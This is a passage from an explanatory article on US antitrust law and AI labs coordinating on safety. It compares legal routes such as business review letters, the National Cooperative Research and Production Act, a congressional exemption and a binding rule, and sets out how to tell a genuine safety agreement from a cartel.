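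Senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Congress was still working on the bill in late November. If the exemption doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate technology companies. They may be reluctant to begin by giving those companies an exemption.

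### Five routes to legal certainty

The lawyer Evan Miller points out in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests. The routes to cooperation differ in what they cover and whom they bind.

| Route | Threat information and testing | Agreed limit on speed | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
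| Business review letter | Suitable for a specific plan | Possible, but approval seems unlikely | None, though a court may find it persuasive |
| Statement like the one from 2014 | Good for threat information | Not covered by the 2014 text | None, though a court may find it persuasive |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Good for joint research and testing | Excludes limits on output | Partial |
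| Exemption passed by Congress | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Full, within its terms |
| Binding government rule | Can require both | Can impose one | Strong, if labs only do what the rule requires |

In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. A letter makes sense for two labs that want to test each other's unreleased models, but it wouldn't stop subscribers or a state government from suing. A general statement wouldn't stop those lawsuits either. Felstead also suggests bringing back the agencies' guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson voted against withdrawing them, so he may be more open to guidance than his comments on an exemption imply.

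The National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. In the subscription example, the labs would owe $120 million instead of $360 million. But the Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it helps least with a pause. Felstead proposes an amendment that would allow limits tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered model vulnerability, if they were temporary, public and open to review.

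Most antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, though many welcomed guidance from agencies. One argued that agencies shouldn't weigh safety against competition, and that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* may forbid them to. If it does, guidance can help with warnings and testing but can't make a general slowdown lawful.

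A binding rule avoids most of these problems because each lab would be obeying the law instead of a deal with its rivals. Labs are also allowed to lobby together for such a rule, and even the subscribers suing them say they don't object to that. But informal encouragement from officials doesn't give the same protection. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to raise prices, even though some officials had known about the scheme. A friendly meeting at the Justice Department, or the White House Accord, probably wouldn't protect a pacing agreement either.

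The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create a government power of this kind. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could stop one reckless lab, but it wouldn't set a common pace for the rest. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would set minimum federal safeguards and generally let states keep laws that are at least as protective.

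### Would a waiver remove an obstacle or shield a cartel?

A slowdown could raise the labs' profits even if they sincerely wanted it for safety. Suppose three labs each spend $10 billion a year on research, mostly to take customers from one another. If all three cut this by half and keep the same customers, each saves $5 billion, whether or not the research was dangerous. Stan notes that the subscribers don't claim in their complaint that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to. So neither good intentions nor higher profits are a good test of whether to grant a waiver.

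The terms of the agreement would tell the government more.

| Term | What a safety agreement would have | Warning sign of a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A danger that outside evaluators can measure | The labs' own view that progress is too fast |
| Subject | Training or use of more dangerous models | Prices, customers or ordinary product features |
| Members' duties | A minimum that any lab may exceed | A ban on doing better than the others |
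| Savings | A required share for safety work | No conditions |
| Duration | A fixed end unless the government renews it | No end date |
| Records | Open to the antitrust agencies | Private |

The most revealing term of an agreement may be which developers have to slow down. If only the leading labs stopped, open-weight developers four months behind could catch up in four months and be two months ahead after six, assuming they kept up their usual pace without the leaders' newer models to learn from. A cartel that lost customers to outsiders this way wouldn't stay profitable for long.

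Amodei's plan is therefore harder to explain as a simple attempt to raise profits than its critics suggest. But the same calculation gives the leading labs a strong reason to ask for restrictions on everyone behind them. Those restrictions might be necessary for safety, since a model can be dangerous even if a smaller company built it. They could also destroy the leaders' cheapest competitors, as Ferguson and Gomez fear. The government should decide whether outsiders have to slow down, using the same capability tests for them as for the leaders.

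A waiver for sharing threat information and testing jointly would remove a fairly small obstacle that good guidance could mostly clear. The legal obstacle to an agreed slowdown is real, but a binding rule looks like the better way past it, because a waiver would let the labs slow down without requiring it, and a lab that changed its mind could still race ahead. If Congress won't pass a rule, a temporary exemption with the terms in the middle column would be a reasonable second choice. It would also have to override state antitrust laws, and it still wouldn't protect the labs from the European Commission.
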